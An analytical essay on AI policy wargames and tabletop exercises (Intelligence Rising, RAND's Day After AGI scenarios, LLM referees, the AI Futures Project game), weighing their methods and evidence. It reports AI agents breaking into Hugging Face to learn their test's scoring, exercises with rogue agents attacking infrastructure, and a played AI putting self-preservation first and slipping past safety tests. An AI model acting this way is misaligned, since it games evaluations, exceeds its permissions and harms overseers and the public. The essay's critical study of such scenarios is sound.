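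Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Teams often discovered near the end that a rival had taken the results of years of work. Theft can bring a second team within reach of transformative AI, and several teams often reached it on the same final turn. Each team then rolled separately to determine whether its system was safe, and one unsafe system was enough for the game to end badly. If two systems each have a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that both are safe is 49 per cent.

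Teams also tended to split into national blocs. Players representing the Chinese government and its company usually planned their moves at the same table, without anyone telling them to. American companies generally sided with the US government, but they wanted favours in return, such as light regulation, and deceived it more often than the Chinese company deceived its own government.

Government players were slow to respond to AI. Some were still working on misinformation or data rules when companies were automating jobs on a large scale or approaching transformative AI. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10, and the facilitators describe it falling to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

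Teams rarely agreed to slow AI development or pursue it jointly. When they did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, and in a few games someone used nuclear weapons. The best endings came after years of building trust and a treaty with strict verification, or after a pause in development before AGI.

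Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that no team ever delayed deploying a transformative system because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost all games. The Singapore Agreement game seems to be an exception, because China spent years on checks, though by then it had no serious rival left. That game may not be one of the 43, but there are forms for only 17 games, so the facilitators could easily have forgotten a similar case.

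### Who played

An appendix to the study lists every game by type of client:

| Group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tank or NGO | 7 |
| University course | 7 |
| Non-academic training course | 6 |
| Student group | 6 |
| Conference | 5 |
| AI company | 4 |
| Academic group | 3 |
| Insurance company | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

None of these categories is a government body. Officials may have played in the three "other" games, or joined through a think tank or training course, but the appendix doesn't count them, so the number of serving officials who played is unknown and could be zero. In March 2025, Gruetzemacher still hoped to run the game for people in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

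Students, trainees and academics played 22 of the 43 games. In at least ten games, most players already worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training for such work. All five conference games took place at effective altruism events, and many people in that movement worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Other groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth. The players knew more about AI than the public does, but many probably already shared the designers' concerns.

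The facilitators report that players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, and often more consistent. But most players came from Europe and the United States, and the facilitators acknowledge that these players were less comfortable in Chinese roles. The finding reflects how Western people with an interest in AI safety imagine the Chinese government, which may be quite different from how it behaves.

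Even so, the facilitators say that years of running the game made them more willing to accept China winning a race to advanced AI, especially under an agreement that protects the independence of Western states. One of their reasons, that losing a race is better than a global catastrophe, doesn't depend on the game. But they also observed that Chinese victories in the game tended to be safer, and game results are weak evidence about the real Chinese government.

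### Assumptions that come back as findings

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for states unless governments act early on regulation or foresight. They also made AI progress faster than their own median forecasts, because they wanted players to conclude that progress might be faster than expected and because a shorter timescale kept the geopolitics familiar. Their findings that companies outpace governments and that policy is reactive therefore partly reflect the game's rules.

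The limit on actions has a similar effect. A government with two policy actions a turn makes ten policy decisions in a five-turn game, which represents ten years. Real governments can work on an AI law, an export ban and an election in the same month, but a team that uses both actions on an election does nothing else for two years of game time.

The designers could test how much the limit on government actions matters by giving governments four actions a turn in half of the games. If policy remained just as reactive, the limit would probably not be the cause. In 2023 they introduced a "policy tree" based on research into how to govern advanced AI, but the study leaves out the games that used it. If the designers have records of those games, comparing them with the others might show whether government teams plan further ahead when they are given policy ideas.

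Nationalisation is an even clearer case. When the American team tries to take over a company, the facilitator requires extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or the courts, but a Chinese takeover faces no such obstacle. The study reports that complete nationalisation is easier and more common in China, often to China's advantage. This may well be true in the real world, but the games provide no independent evidence for it.

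The victory conditions also encourage some of the conflict. The facilitators note that states build up military and cyber power partly because a large enough lead wins the game. A team in second place has little to lose by attacking when a rival is about to win. The facilitators call it unacceptable that humanity's survival so often depends on a dice roll, but this results from their own decision to settle the question with dice.

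Other observed behavior depended less on the rules. Government teams were free to prepare for future problems but seldom did. The Chinese teams sat together without being told to, and teams cheated on treaties they could have kept. The players made these choices freely, though they had no careers or countries to lose. The refusal to delay deployment is harder to interpret, because a team that waited on the last turn might give up its only chance to win.

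The designers' main reply is that, by 2024, the pace they had exaggerated for effect had turned out to be "surprisingly more accurate" than they had expected. This is a good answer to the objection that the game moves too fast, but it doesn't show that governments are as passive as the game makes them, or that companies would ignore safety as readily as the players did.

The study is candid about its other weaknesses:

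- The facilitators were few, and found new colleagues through their own professional networks. They had both the opportunity and, perhaps without realising it, the inclination to push stories in particular directions.
- They regularly exchanged lessons, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between three strangers.
- They sometimes ruled differently on nationalisation and on the safety of advanced systems, which makes their games harder to compare.
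- Players were mostly young, well educated and affluent, and from Europe or North America.
- The game concentrates on large companies, whereas start-ups led much of the real progress. It also fails to capture the rise of companies that release their models for anyone to download.

### What players are said to learn

The game's first stated aim is to make transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams in government and business, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a project page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The facilitators think it succeeds. They report that players' beliefs can change greatly, and that players become more humble about planning when other teams wreck their strategies. They also report that players learn how important cybersecurity and computing power are, and better understand why a rival government or company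 acts as it does.

These impressions come from talking to players during and just after games. The format probably affects them, since the facilitators found players more engaged and creative in person. Online players tended to get distracted by their email. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten the game and that "it just doesn't work", though a version of about three hours exists.

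A more rigorous evaluation has been promised but does not appear to have been published. CSER says that the team surveys players before and after games, and that papers using the results "will be published shortly". The 2024 preprint of the *Futures* study mentioned a forthcoming evaluation by Lara Mani, one of the game's contributors, and others. The journal version still described a study based on surveys and interviews as forthcoming, but no longer said who was writing it.

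Even a good survey couldn't show whether the players' new beliefs were correct. Axios quotes Gruetzemacher as hoping the game would help the administration in Washington see the need for coordination on developing AI. Researchers could count greater support for coordination in a survey as successful learning, even though the game's rules had helped make a lack of coordination disastrous.

The debrief offers some protection. In the early version, Avin and colleagues revealed the secret moves at the end and asked players to record any disagreements with the facilitator's rulings. A player who thinks Congress would have approved a takeover can say so before the others leave believing it would not have. If the designers published these objections, readers could see which rulings experts found hardest to believe.

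No published account appears to trace a change in a government's or company's plans to Intelligence Rising. Institutions have shown some interest in the charity's newer work. At the SXSW London festival, it joined Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency for a session on *Science 2030*, a role-play about AI in scientific research. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* advertises the role-play as a way to stress-test the next five years. The session doesn't show that either organisation has changed a policy because of the method.

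### Language models as referees

The need for expert facilitators also limits research. Three people ran 43 games in almost four years, and no two games were alike. A language model could referee hundreds of games, including repeated runs of the same game with one rule changed. But its "world model" would then determine what happens, and designers would need to know how consistent its rulings are.

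In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested this with an exercise about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents taking an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Players in roles such as the laboratory, the investigators and the regulator state what they want to do, how likely it is to work, and the arguments for and against. A referee turns this into a target number for a twenty-sided die. Epstein took 378 scripted actions from nine games, kept every die roll the same and changed only the referee.

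Under the exercise's rulebook, an action with a stated 60 per cent chance of success needs a roll of at least 9. Players add one to the roll for each argument in favour beyond the number against, up to three. In Epstein's example, a player with a bonus of two rolls a 10, for a total of 12, and succeeds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging the same action without the rulebook, set the target at 12 and gave no bonus, so the same roll of 10 failed.

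The rulebook itself favours players who list more arguments. Each bonus point adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success on a twenty-sided die, and listing more arguments can add up to 15 percentage points. Players estimated their chance of success at 58.5 per cent on average, but the rulebook gave them an average of 74.3 per cent. The bonuses probably explain much of that difference.

Epstein then had the same models rule on the same actions again. The table shows how often a ruling changed from success to failure or the reverse.

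| How the model decides | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts the rulebook's target | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| Sets the target itself | 15.9% | 13.5% |

Giving the models a rule to start from made them much more consistent. Replacing one model with the other changed outcomes only about three percentage points more often than running the same model twice, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that difference. A designer's choice of procedure therefore seems to matter more than the choice between these two models.

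A panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Total successes rose only from 271 to 279, so the overall success rate hides most of the disagreement between the panel and the rulebook. The panel also gave no useful warning about which rulings were doubtful. Its members disagreed about as much on the changed rulings as on the others, and none used the option to mark a ruling as unsure.

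Such changes matter less when a conclusion is based on many rulings. The exercise's finding that players would adopt a condition on releasing future AI agents depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games on every referee's first run, and one repeat run reduced the count to eight. The finding that the next generation of agents would resume its predecessors' work depended on only 15 rulings. It held in six games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the count changed every time a model repeated its rulings.

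By this standard, the endings of Intelligence Rising are fragile. Whether humanity survives can depend on one ruling about a system's safety and one roll of the dice, so forty-three games are a poor basis for deciding which strategies lead to a good future. They are enough to notice that players often steal secrets, because players get many chances to do so.

Epstein's test measures consistency but not accuracy. It includes no human referees or correct answers, and the players followed a script, so they couldn't respond to a changed ruling. Epstein also belongs to the Long Game Project, which created the exercise. Matlin's demand for a safety case that outsiders can audit would apply here too, since a model that referees a policy game can influence its conclusions as much as a model that plays in it. An auditor would need to see each ruling and the reasons for it.

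Human referees deserve the same scrutiny. Epstein cites the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who argues that the referee is the dominant player in a game and that researchers should analyse referees' behaviour as they do everyone else's. In the *Futures* study, the referees instead analysed the players. Nobody has published a measure of how often Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher would rule differently on the same move, or how often each would reverse a ruling a month later. They could measure both by writing up fifty moves from past games, ruling on them separately, and doing so again after a month.

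## RAND's two-hour Day After AGI exercises

RAND's Day After AGI exercises take two hours, and the designers write both turns of the crisis beforehand. Intelligence Rising takes at least three hours and needs a facilitator who can invent the consequences of any move. Each RAND exercise has ten to sixteen players, who need no preparation and act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. RAND runs the exercises on a platform called Infinite Potential to learn what information, tools and plans the US government would need in an AI crisis.

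### A meeting in two turns

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how a session works. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the committee meeting. Each player takes a post on the committee and represents its interests, without imitating the real officeholder. In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on the crisis and answers questions. The players then discuss their aims, consider courses of action from their fictional staffs, and recommend something to the president.

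In the second turn the crisis usually gets worse, though sometimes it goes in an unexpected direction instead. The committee meets again, and at the end the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first decision. In some sessions the players also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to find what somebody could have done earlier to prevent it or limit the damage.

The scenario is normally set 12 to 18 months in the future. Players assume that technology, politics and the weak points in national infrastructure are much as they are today, except where the briefing differs. This saves the facilitator from explaining an imaginary world and lets officials use what they know about their own departments.

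The staff present a list of courses of action, much as in a forced-choice game, but players can ask for other options. Nobody adjudicates the players' decisions, and the second briefing is written in advance, so a committee that recommends confronting a foreign country faces the same events as one that recommends waiting. RAND calls these sessions tabletop exercises, but they are closer to decision games.

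The format reflects how Smith and colleagues expect AI policy to develop. They think the effects of AGI could be so large, and are so hard to foresee, that the US government is unlikely to deal with them mainly through policies made in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises instead, so they consider contingency planning the useful preparation. Since nobody knows which expertise will matter, they would rather gather ideas from many people briefly than from a few at length. The risk is that a government which expects to make policy in crises will neglect the laws that might prevent them. Backcasting, which guards against that, was a standard step when RAND developed the method but is now optional.

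### The original exercises

The Day After exercises began with a study for the US Air Force of what would happen if more countries acquired nuclear weapons. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, used four scenarios, about the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia. Teams of 6 to 12 people acted as the president's advisers and worked through three steps, each of which ended with a memo to the president:

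1. *The day of*: a crisis upsets the nuclear status quo.
2. *The day after*: someone has used a nuclear weapon.
3. *The day before*: the team goes back months or years and chooses policies that would make such a crisis less likely or less harmful.

Millot and colleagues wanted to know what the people who support American defence policy thought. They rejected a literature review because it would have covered only the few who publish, and interviews because they would have taken too long. Answers to a questionnaire would have depended on its wording, and percentages would have looked more precise than they were. They also rejected a two-sided game, with one team playing the new nuclear power, because each game might have gone differently, which would have made the teams hard to compare. A Day After exercise therefore has no opposing team, with the disadvantage that nobody reacts to what the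 committee does.

About half of the 239 participants worked for the executive branch, the military or Congress. Millot and colleagues claimed to have found the main schools of thought in Washington, but did not claim that their findings had "statistical relevance". The study was a survey of opinion, though they also published a separate volume of materials so that teachers could run the exercises.

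From January to June 1995, RAND used the method to study information warfare for the Pentagon. The exercise, "The Day After... in Cyberspace", was set in 2000, with Iran threatening Saudi Arabia while computer systems fail across the United States. In one incident, a logic bomb (hidden code that does damage when triggered) crashes a passenger train (Nextgov, *Geography no safeguard against information warfare*, 1996). The players were senior security officials and people from the telecommunications and computer industries. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports six runs of the exercise, but their shorter summary, *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (1996), reports three.

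Molander and colleagues drew five recommendations from the exercise, including a single office close to the president to lead on the threat and an immediate assessment of the country's vulnerabilities. They also recommended that the government study a "minimum essential information infrastructure", the smallest set of systems, rules and incentives that would keep the country working during an attack. Players liked this idea but weren't sure how to achieve it. The exercise had already presented it as a possible initiative, so the recommendation doesn't show that players would have thought of it themselves.

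### What the 1990s exercises changed

A Pentagon spokeswoman told Nextgov that the cyberspace report was useful to the department's continuing review of information warfare. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists thought such exercises were very influential because senior people took part. John Pescatore, an information security specialist, called the proposed White House office a "bureaucratic" response and pointed out that there was no money for a protective strategy.

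RAND ran a second version of the exercise with about 60 participants on 23 March 1996, to suggest research that would make American information systems more secure. It published the results as *An Exploration of Cyberspace Security R&D Investment Strategies for DARPA* (1996). DARPA is the Pentagon's research agency. Kevin Kennedy, an Air Force officer, and other military fellows at Harvard borrowed incidents from the exercise for a paper on protecting information systems.

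Two larger developments in 1996 look more like institutional uptake. In July, President Clinton created a commission on protecting critical infrastructure. This was a real institutional change, but it grew out of a presidential directive on infrastructure and the working group that followed. Later that year, a Pentagon task force recommended putting one official in charge of defence against information warfare and establishing a "minimum essential information infrastructure". RAND's work used the same phrase, which suggests that the idea had spread from there, but the recommendation alone doesn't show that anyone adopted it.

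The Pentagon had also set up a board on information warfare in January 1995, the month the exercises began, so it was already worried about the subject. The exercises may well have helped shape its thinking, but this evidence doesn't show that they led to any lasting change in powers, staff or budget.

### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with small changes between runs. It is set in late 2025 or early 2026, sooner than the usual 12 to 18 months ahead. In the scenario, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. It targeted driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

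What the players wanted to do depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspect | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and act first to stop Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads | Partner needed at once |

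These responses exclude one another because the United States can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week. If American forces were moving towards Taiwan, Chinese leaders would have good reason to see a request to shut down their networks as preparation for an attack. But if China were guilty, an offer of cooperation would give it time and perhaps reveal American weaknesses. The sharpest conflict is between the first response and the other two, since China's help would be useful against both terrorists and a rogue AI.

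A simple calculation shows why the players cared so much about attribution, or working out who carried out an attack. Let *p* be the probability that China did it, *M* the harm from mobilising against an innocent China, and *C* the harm from cooperating with a guilty one. If the correct choice does no harm in either case, mobilising has the lower expected harm only when *pC* > (1 − *p*)*M*, which simplifies to *p* > *M*/(*M* + *C*). If wrongly mobilising would be three times as bad as wrongly cooperating, the committee should be more than 75 per cent sure that China is guilty before it mobilises.

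The players also looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures could still be expensive, and the players asked for estimates of the economic and social damage that their emergency actions might cause. They said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. This is worrying because the government is likely to be most uncertain about further attacks when it knows least about who is responsible for the first.

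A week later in the scenario, the committee learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

In all four runs, players wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. All four groups considered cooperation with China vital and wished a private channel for discussing rogue AI already existed. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the communications any joint response would depend on. In the two groups that discussed the public's role, some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared civilians would destroy systems needed for recovery.

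The second turn could be a memorable lesson for players who wanted to confront China in the first. But in every run players learn that AI agents were responsible, so they might become more reluctant to blame China than real evidence would justify. People who accept an invitation to a "Day After AGI" exercise also have reason to suspect AI from the start, unlike officials facing a real attack. RAND could test both effects by sometimes making China or a terrorist group the culprit, and by asking players privately, before any discussion, how likely each suspect is to be responsible.

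### Who played the principals

Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and 11 of those 17 played in the same run.

| Run | Current or former officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |
| All | 17 | 33 |

Seven of the officials were or had been principals, and ten were staff. Smith and colleagues don't give separate totals for serving and former officials. In the third run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts, whose discussion is probably a poor guide to how a real Principals Committee would behave. RAND invited officials partly for their interest in AI, or on the recommendation of AI policy experts, so they may have taken the scenario more seriously than their colleagues would.

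Smith and colleagues report that players in all four runs worried about attribution, wanted to be able to shut down selected machines, and favoured cooperation with China against the rogue agents. The fourth group was made up entirely of officials and the others mostly of analysts, so their agreement makes these findings more credible. But all four groups had heard much the same briefing, which may explain some of the agreement. When a finding comes from only one or two runs, Smith and colleagues don't say which, so readers can't tell whether the officials shared it.

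### How notes become findings

A notetaker at each session records the questions that players struggle with and the tools or plans that they ask for. The notetaker also records needs that players only imply. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from different runs and sort what they find into three categories:

- A *key issue* is a judgement on which the players' decisions depended, such as who carried out the attack.
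- A *capability* is something players wanted the government to be able to do, such as trace an AI agent to its owner.
- A *playbook* is a plan they wanted to have ready, such as one for shutting down vulnerable infrastructure.

One concern can lead to a key issue, a capability and a playbook. Players asked whether the government could shut down the riskiest robots and vehicles without shutting down all of them, and this question became a key issue. The analysts inferred a need for ways to do this with the manufacturers, which became a capability. The plan for carrying out such a shutdown became a playbook. The Robot Insurgency report has seven key issues, seven main capabilities and five playbooks.

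This is a sensible way to collect ideas, and it suits the purpose Parson favoured for simulations, which was to prompt new ideas about poorly understood problems. Smith and colleagues cite Parson's chapter in support of using games on such problems. But the results are a record of what players said they wanted, as RAND's analysts interpreted it. The players had no budget, so they could ask for secure communications, backup systems and better AI analysis without giving anything up. Smith and colleagues also do not report whether two analysts working separately would have identified the same needs from the same notes.

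The scenario may also have prompted some of the players' answers. In RAND's synopsis of the first turn, the government is already considering military options against suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems to contain AI agents, so players who then discuss how to shut systems down are partly responding to the scenario. Similarly, attribution was prominent partly because the designers withheld the attacker's identity.

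The 1995 exercise also left players unsure who was attacking, and Molander and colleagues concluded that the government had no adequate way to tell attacks from accidents. Thirty years later, players were still asking for better attribution. The problem may be very hard, or the government may have done too little about it, but an exercise that hides the attacker's identity in the first turn will tend to produce this finding whenever it is run. The 1995 players broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not be an effective defence, while the 2025 players wanted to shut down infected systems but doubted that the government could.

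Smith and colleagues propose giving future players some of what earlier players asked for, such as a way to attribute the attack quickly, which would improve the exercise. If RAND gave that ability to a random half of the groups, it could see whether faster attribution changes their recommendations or whether they just argue about something else. This would turn the exercise from an exploration of the problem into an alternative conditions game, in Bartels's terms.

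### An AGI race, a virus and a European version

In Two Moonshots, the committee first learns that China plans to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks for government support because it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. Players had to judge whether each technical claim was credible, and wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself.

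The players disagreed mainly about how valuable it would be to reach AGI first. Players who expected a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if that meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Both groups wanted to know how much time they had, and their answers depended on how they defined AGI. A committee could therefore spend much of its two hours arguing about strategy because its members defined AGI differently.

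Viral Uplift begins with the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The virus causes a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants. Players debated whether AI had fundamentally changed the biological threat or only made existing threats worse, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. These would also help in a natural pandemic, so a government could improve them without settling either debate.

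RAND has also used the method in Europe, with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials acting as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer has government backing, to carry out cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download, so any influence the government had over the first developer no longer solves the problem.

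The European players had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and wanted to agree on thresholds for this beforehand. These three sessions involved at least 45 senior officials, compared with 17 current and former officials in the four runs of Robot Insurgency.

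The series has grown quickly. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by about October 2025, with more than 1,400 hours of play across all participants. At two hours per run, that is about 700 player seats, or 13 to 14 per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds but doesn't break it down by scenario. The reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift together cover 20 runs, at most a tenth of the total.

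### Do players decide better afterwards?

RAND presents the games as a way for participants to refine how they make decisions in a crisis. Girven writes that the runs also reveal "how decision quality changes as the pace of technology accelerates". Both claims require a standard for judging decisions. Smith and colleagues give no such standard for Robot Insurgency, and they report no test of the players before or after the exercise and no later follow-up. RAND's summaries of the other scenarios don't mention a standard, tests or follow-up either.

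The 1995 exercise provides the closest thing to a measure of learning. Molander and colleagues observed that participants took the threat of information warfare far more seriously as they learned about it and debated it, and noticed the same change in themselves. This is evidence that the exercise changed attitudes, but not that the new attitudes were more accurate, since the players had just spent hours on a story in which the threat was real and severe.

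The published follow-up is mostly further research by RAND. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five RAND exercises, interviews and a literature review to give advice on how businesses and civil society can manage AI risks. This is a reasonable use of the notes, but it doesn't show that a government or company changed its plans.

With hundreds of runs, RAND could study what players learn without an elaborate setup. Some people have presumably played more than one scenario. Before each discussion, every player could write down what they need to know and what they would recommend, and judges who didn't know who had played before could grade the answers. If experienced players did better on an unfamiliar scenario, that would be some evidence that the lessons transfer. Returning players may be keener or better informed to begin with,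 so RAND would need to compare each player's later answers with their first ones and vary which scenario came first.

### The July 2026 break-in

In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported on the Hugging Face break-in, the incident behind Epstein's refereeing experiment. Hundreds of AI agents took part, and they had communicated with one another although they were supposed to be isolated. They seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the OpenAI cybersecurity test they were taking was scored.

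Robot Insurgency anticipated the basic problem of AI agents attacking computer systems without anyone telling them to. Its players also saw that the response would depend on understanding the agents' goals, and that private companies would have much of the necessary expertise. METR's investigation is the kind of analysis they asked for, but it came the following month, and the players wanted it during the crisis. The European exercise added the problem of relying on a developer for information about its own model, a natural concern when the agents come from that developer's test.

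Players had also wanted a way to tell whether an attack by an AI agent was accidental or intentional. The break-in shows that it may be neither, since the agents acted with a purpose that OpenAI hadn't given them. A playbook with one plan for accidents and another for deliberate attacks would leave officials unsure which to use.

Much of the scenario didn't happen in July. The real agents came from a known company's test and seem to have been looking for information about their scores, whereas the fictional ones had no known owner or motive, killed people and took over factories. So the break-in didn't test the players' ideas about counterattacks, backup infrastructure or cooperation with China. The resemblance also doesn't show much skill at forecasting, because RAND had nine scenarios by late 2025, covering many of the dangers that AI researchers discuss, and a real incident was likely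 to resemble one of them in some way. Girven says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction.

RAND published its reports on these scenarios and on the European sessions by 1 July 2026, too early to document whether anyone used the lessons in responding to the break-in. Better evidence of preparedness would be a response plan from before July that cites the exercises, or an account from an official who had played Robot Insurgency and then worked on the real incident. RAND could ask the people it invited for either.

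## The AI Futures Project's superintelligence exercise and whether role-play predicts decisions

The AI Futures Project is a small non-profit that forecasts AI. It is best known for *AI 2027*, released in April 2025, a detailed story about the following few years. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on governance at OpenAI. In the project's games, someone plays the AI, whereas in RAND's exercises everyone plays an official and the AI appears only in the briefing. Most of the project's games end with superintelligence, meaning AI that does everything better than the best humans, and does it faster and more cheaply.

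### Four hours, and a player for the AI

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. It begins at the story's April 2027 point, when an American company has just built a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs better than the best engineers, and China has stolen its weights and is running its own copy. The organisers start there because they consider it the last part of their story that is close to a robust prediction. They also think major governments are unlikely to intervene before then.

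Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen players, whose roles included the US president, the president's chief of staff, and one person representing everyone working on AI safety. A member of the project's team facilitated. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months, so a four-hour session can fit at most eight rounds, or about two years if each round covers three months.

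Steven Adler, who had reviewed *AI 2027* before its release, played the AI. A dice roll decided the AI's values. It wasn't evil, but it would choose preserving itself over doing right by humanity if it had to. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would make better plans than he could. The humans may therefore win only because they are playing against a person. The AI can win only if the facilitator accepts that its plans would work, although nobody in the room can check them.

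In Adler's session, AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, which was faster than most of the forecasters' own central estimates. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but *AI 2027* puts their median dates, by which each thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, between 2028 and 2035. A game set at those dates would give governments between one and eight more years. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, still expected fast progress in August 2026, when he told Lawfare that superintelligence would probably arrive before 2030 if nobody slowed it down.

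The organisers describe the endings only in general terms. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a third world war. Sometimes the governments fail to react and the leading company ends up in power. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

### How the games fed the story

About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the story in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, according to its foreword. Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun in the interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that the team wrote the story one period at a time. When the team reached the stranger events of 2027, it stopped writing and ran games to get ideas for what might come next. It considered turning one of the games directly into the story, but decided to write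 the story from scratch.

Kokotajlo's favourite example of an idea from a game is the lie detector. Some players proposed having their very capable AIs invent a reliable one, and the organisers agreed that this was probably possible. The American and Chinese governments could then ask each other's leaders every day whether anyone was breaking a treaty, which made a treaty much easier to trust. The president also used the device to test officials' loyalty. Many turned out to be disloyal, and a coup and a counter-coup followed.

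This is a good use of a game, and the one Parson recommended. Nobody on the team had been thinking about lie detectors, and a reader can judge whether they would make treaties easier without believing anything else that happened in the session. The game provides no evidence on whether such a device can be built, because the organisers ruled that it could.

The exercise and *AI 2027* now influence each other, since the story supplies the exercise's starting point and pace. A session that ends much as the story does is therefore only weak support for it, because assumptions built into the exercise can reappear as findings, as they can in Intelligence Rising.

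### Two governments, two endings

One participant has described playing two versions of the exercise with different starting assumptions. In the first, the American government was more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried one. The American government and the companies behaved as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

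The player's explanation is bargaining power. If talks fail, the United States can go back to racing, which it will probably win, so China has reason to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. China can't make the same threat because it has less computing power. In the first game, China couldn't persuade even trading partners such as Brazil to support a counterproposal to the US deal, because they were afraid of opposing the United States.

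Two games can't show that the choice of government caused the difference. If it made no difference, and the humans had the same chance of winning each game, the probability of a win followed by a loss could be as high as one in four, which is too high to rule out luck. If the organisers ran four games of each version, and the humans won all four of the first and lost all four of the second, the probability of that result under the same assumption would be at most one in 256.

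Other things may also have changed between the games. In each game, the person playing the AI draws its goals from a range of good and bad ones. In the Chinese version, the AI sought power within some ethical limits, and the companies' safety tests missed this because they targeted blatant misbehaviour. A friendlier AI might have let a weak Chinese plan succeed. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, though it had only about nine months before superintelligence arrived. The AI also gained much of its influence by persuading people, and the participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive.

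The comparison is still useful because it drew attention to an argument that people can examine without playing. They can ask whether China really has so little to offer, or whether Brazil would stay out of it. A fairer test would keep the AI's goals and the starting date fixed, change only the government, and use new players each time.

Games cannot show how likely a government is to be competent and worried, however many are run. The first version resembled the plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it assumes the government follows the advice. The humans therefore won easily in a game whose organisers had taken what may be the hardest step for granted.

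An animal advocacy group adapted the exercise and ran it with 19 leaders of its movement in Warsaw in September 2025. That game and an earlier version both ended with the United States and China heading for war and animal welfare forgotten. The group concluded that ordinary campaigning may be too slow for a world with AGI. It also said that next time it would require players to use more of their actions on animals, which shows how much the ending depended on the rules for using turns.

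### Ninety minutes or six hours

The evidence on what players learn consists entirely of opinions about the exercise. The AI Futures Project says that it and many participants have found the exercise helpful for thinking about AGI. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a recruitment post, reports positive reviews and describes a plan for an online version in which language models play the other characters. The team hopes millions of people will eventually play it. No published study appears to test whether players understand anything better afterwards.

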